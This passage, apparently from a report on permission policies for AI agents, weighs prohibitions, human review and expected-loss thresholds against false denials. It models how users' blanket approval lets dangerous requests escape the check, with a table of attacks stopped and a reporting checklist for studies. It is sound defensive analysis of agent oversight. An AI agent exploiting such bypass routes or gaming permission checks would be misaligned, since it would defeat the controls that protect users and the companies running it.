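But prohibitions also block useful work, which is easy to overlook because nobody has to justify each denial. A company also can't prohibit everything that might go badly wrong, since almost any useful payment or message could. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the case for weighing costs by treating human approval as an optimization problem. In one example, reviewing an action costs three times the harm expected from leaving it unreviewed. The best policy in the model is still to review about a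 fifth of actions, because unreviewed mistakes lead to further mistakes.

A company can combine the two approaches. The rule in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets an agent act only if both the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a large loss is below a separate limit. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds budgets for interruptions, and recommends either fixing the weights for different costs before the test or reporting each cost separately. Otherwise, a developer could choose the weights that make its product look best.

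For the invoice errand, the company might block payments above a set amount, require a phone call before paying a changed account, and use the expected-loss rule for everything else. Ali and colleagues similarly suggest a stricter threshold for tools that change something than for tools that only read. Each type of action then needs its own curve, because p, the harm and the loss from a denial differ between types.

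### Redrawing the curve with blanket approval

So far, the plot assumes that every request goes through the policy. The formula given earlier, (1 − b) × c, corrects for the share b of dangerous requests that bypass the policy because of blanket approval. Stricter settings raise the catch rate c, but they may also raise b.

Nobody has measured how quickly b rises with false denials, so the response rates in this table are assumptions. At a rate of 0.5, each additional percentage point of false denials causes a further 0.5% of dangerous requests to escape the check. Each cell gives the share of all attacks stopped.

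| Setting | Assumed rate 0 | Assumed rate 0.25 | Assumed rate 0.5 | Assumed rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and tenant rules | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Threshold 90 | 73.7% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 71.0% |
| Threshold 75 | 74.6% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 71.1% |
| Threshold 60 | 83.0% | 79.1% | 75.3% | 67.6% |
| Threshold 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% | 74.4% | 57.2% |
| Threshold 40 | 98.0% | 82.8% | 67.5% | 37.1% |
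| Threshold 25 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 55.0% | 10.1% |

With no response from users, the strictest threshold stops the most attacks. The best threshold moves to 50 at a response rate of 0.25 and to 60 at a rate of 0.5. At a rate of 1, the simple rules stop more attacks than any threshold, and the strictest threshold stops only a tenth of attacks.

Moving from 75 to 60 reduces protection only if the rate is above about 0.7. That would be a strong reaction to false denials, because 14 extra percentage points of them would push about 10 more percentage points of dangerous requests outside the check.

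The expected-loss rule shifts in the same direction. Suppose p is 0.001 and the loss from harm is 5,000 times the loss from a denial. Suppose also that blanket approval covers the same share of legitimate requests as of dangerous ones, so that it prevents some false denials. The best threshold is then 40 with no response and 50 at a rate of 0.25. At 0.5, the simple rules have the lowest expected loss, but it is only about 1% lower than at thresholds of 60 and 75.

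The straight-line response is a simplification, since users might tolerate false denials up to a point and then give up all at once. The table also leaves out people who would grant blanket approval under any policy, and any sandbox that still protects them. An administrator can keep b near zero by removing the bypass option, but some employees may then move their work to a tool the company doesn't control. A company with its own data should replace the assumed rates with the share of risky actions that escaped the check at each setting it tried.

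### A reporting checklist

A study of a permission policy should report:

- the model, agent software, tasks and attacks, which should be the same for every policy on the plot;
- results for every setting tested, along with no policy and the simplest reasonable rules;
- the number of attacks stopped, legitimate actions denied and tasks completed, with intervals for the differences between policies;
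- separate results for each type of task and attack;
- who or what answered the prompts, how many approvals each completed task needed, and the completion rate with no approvals;
- the assumed values of p, harm and the cost of a denial, and how far each could change before another setting became the best choice;
- any fixed prohibitions, and the legitimate work they block;
- how many risky actions escaped the policy through blanket approval, and what still protected the user when they did.
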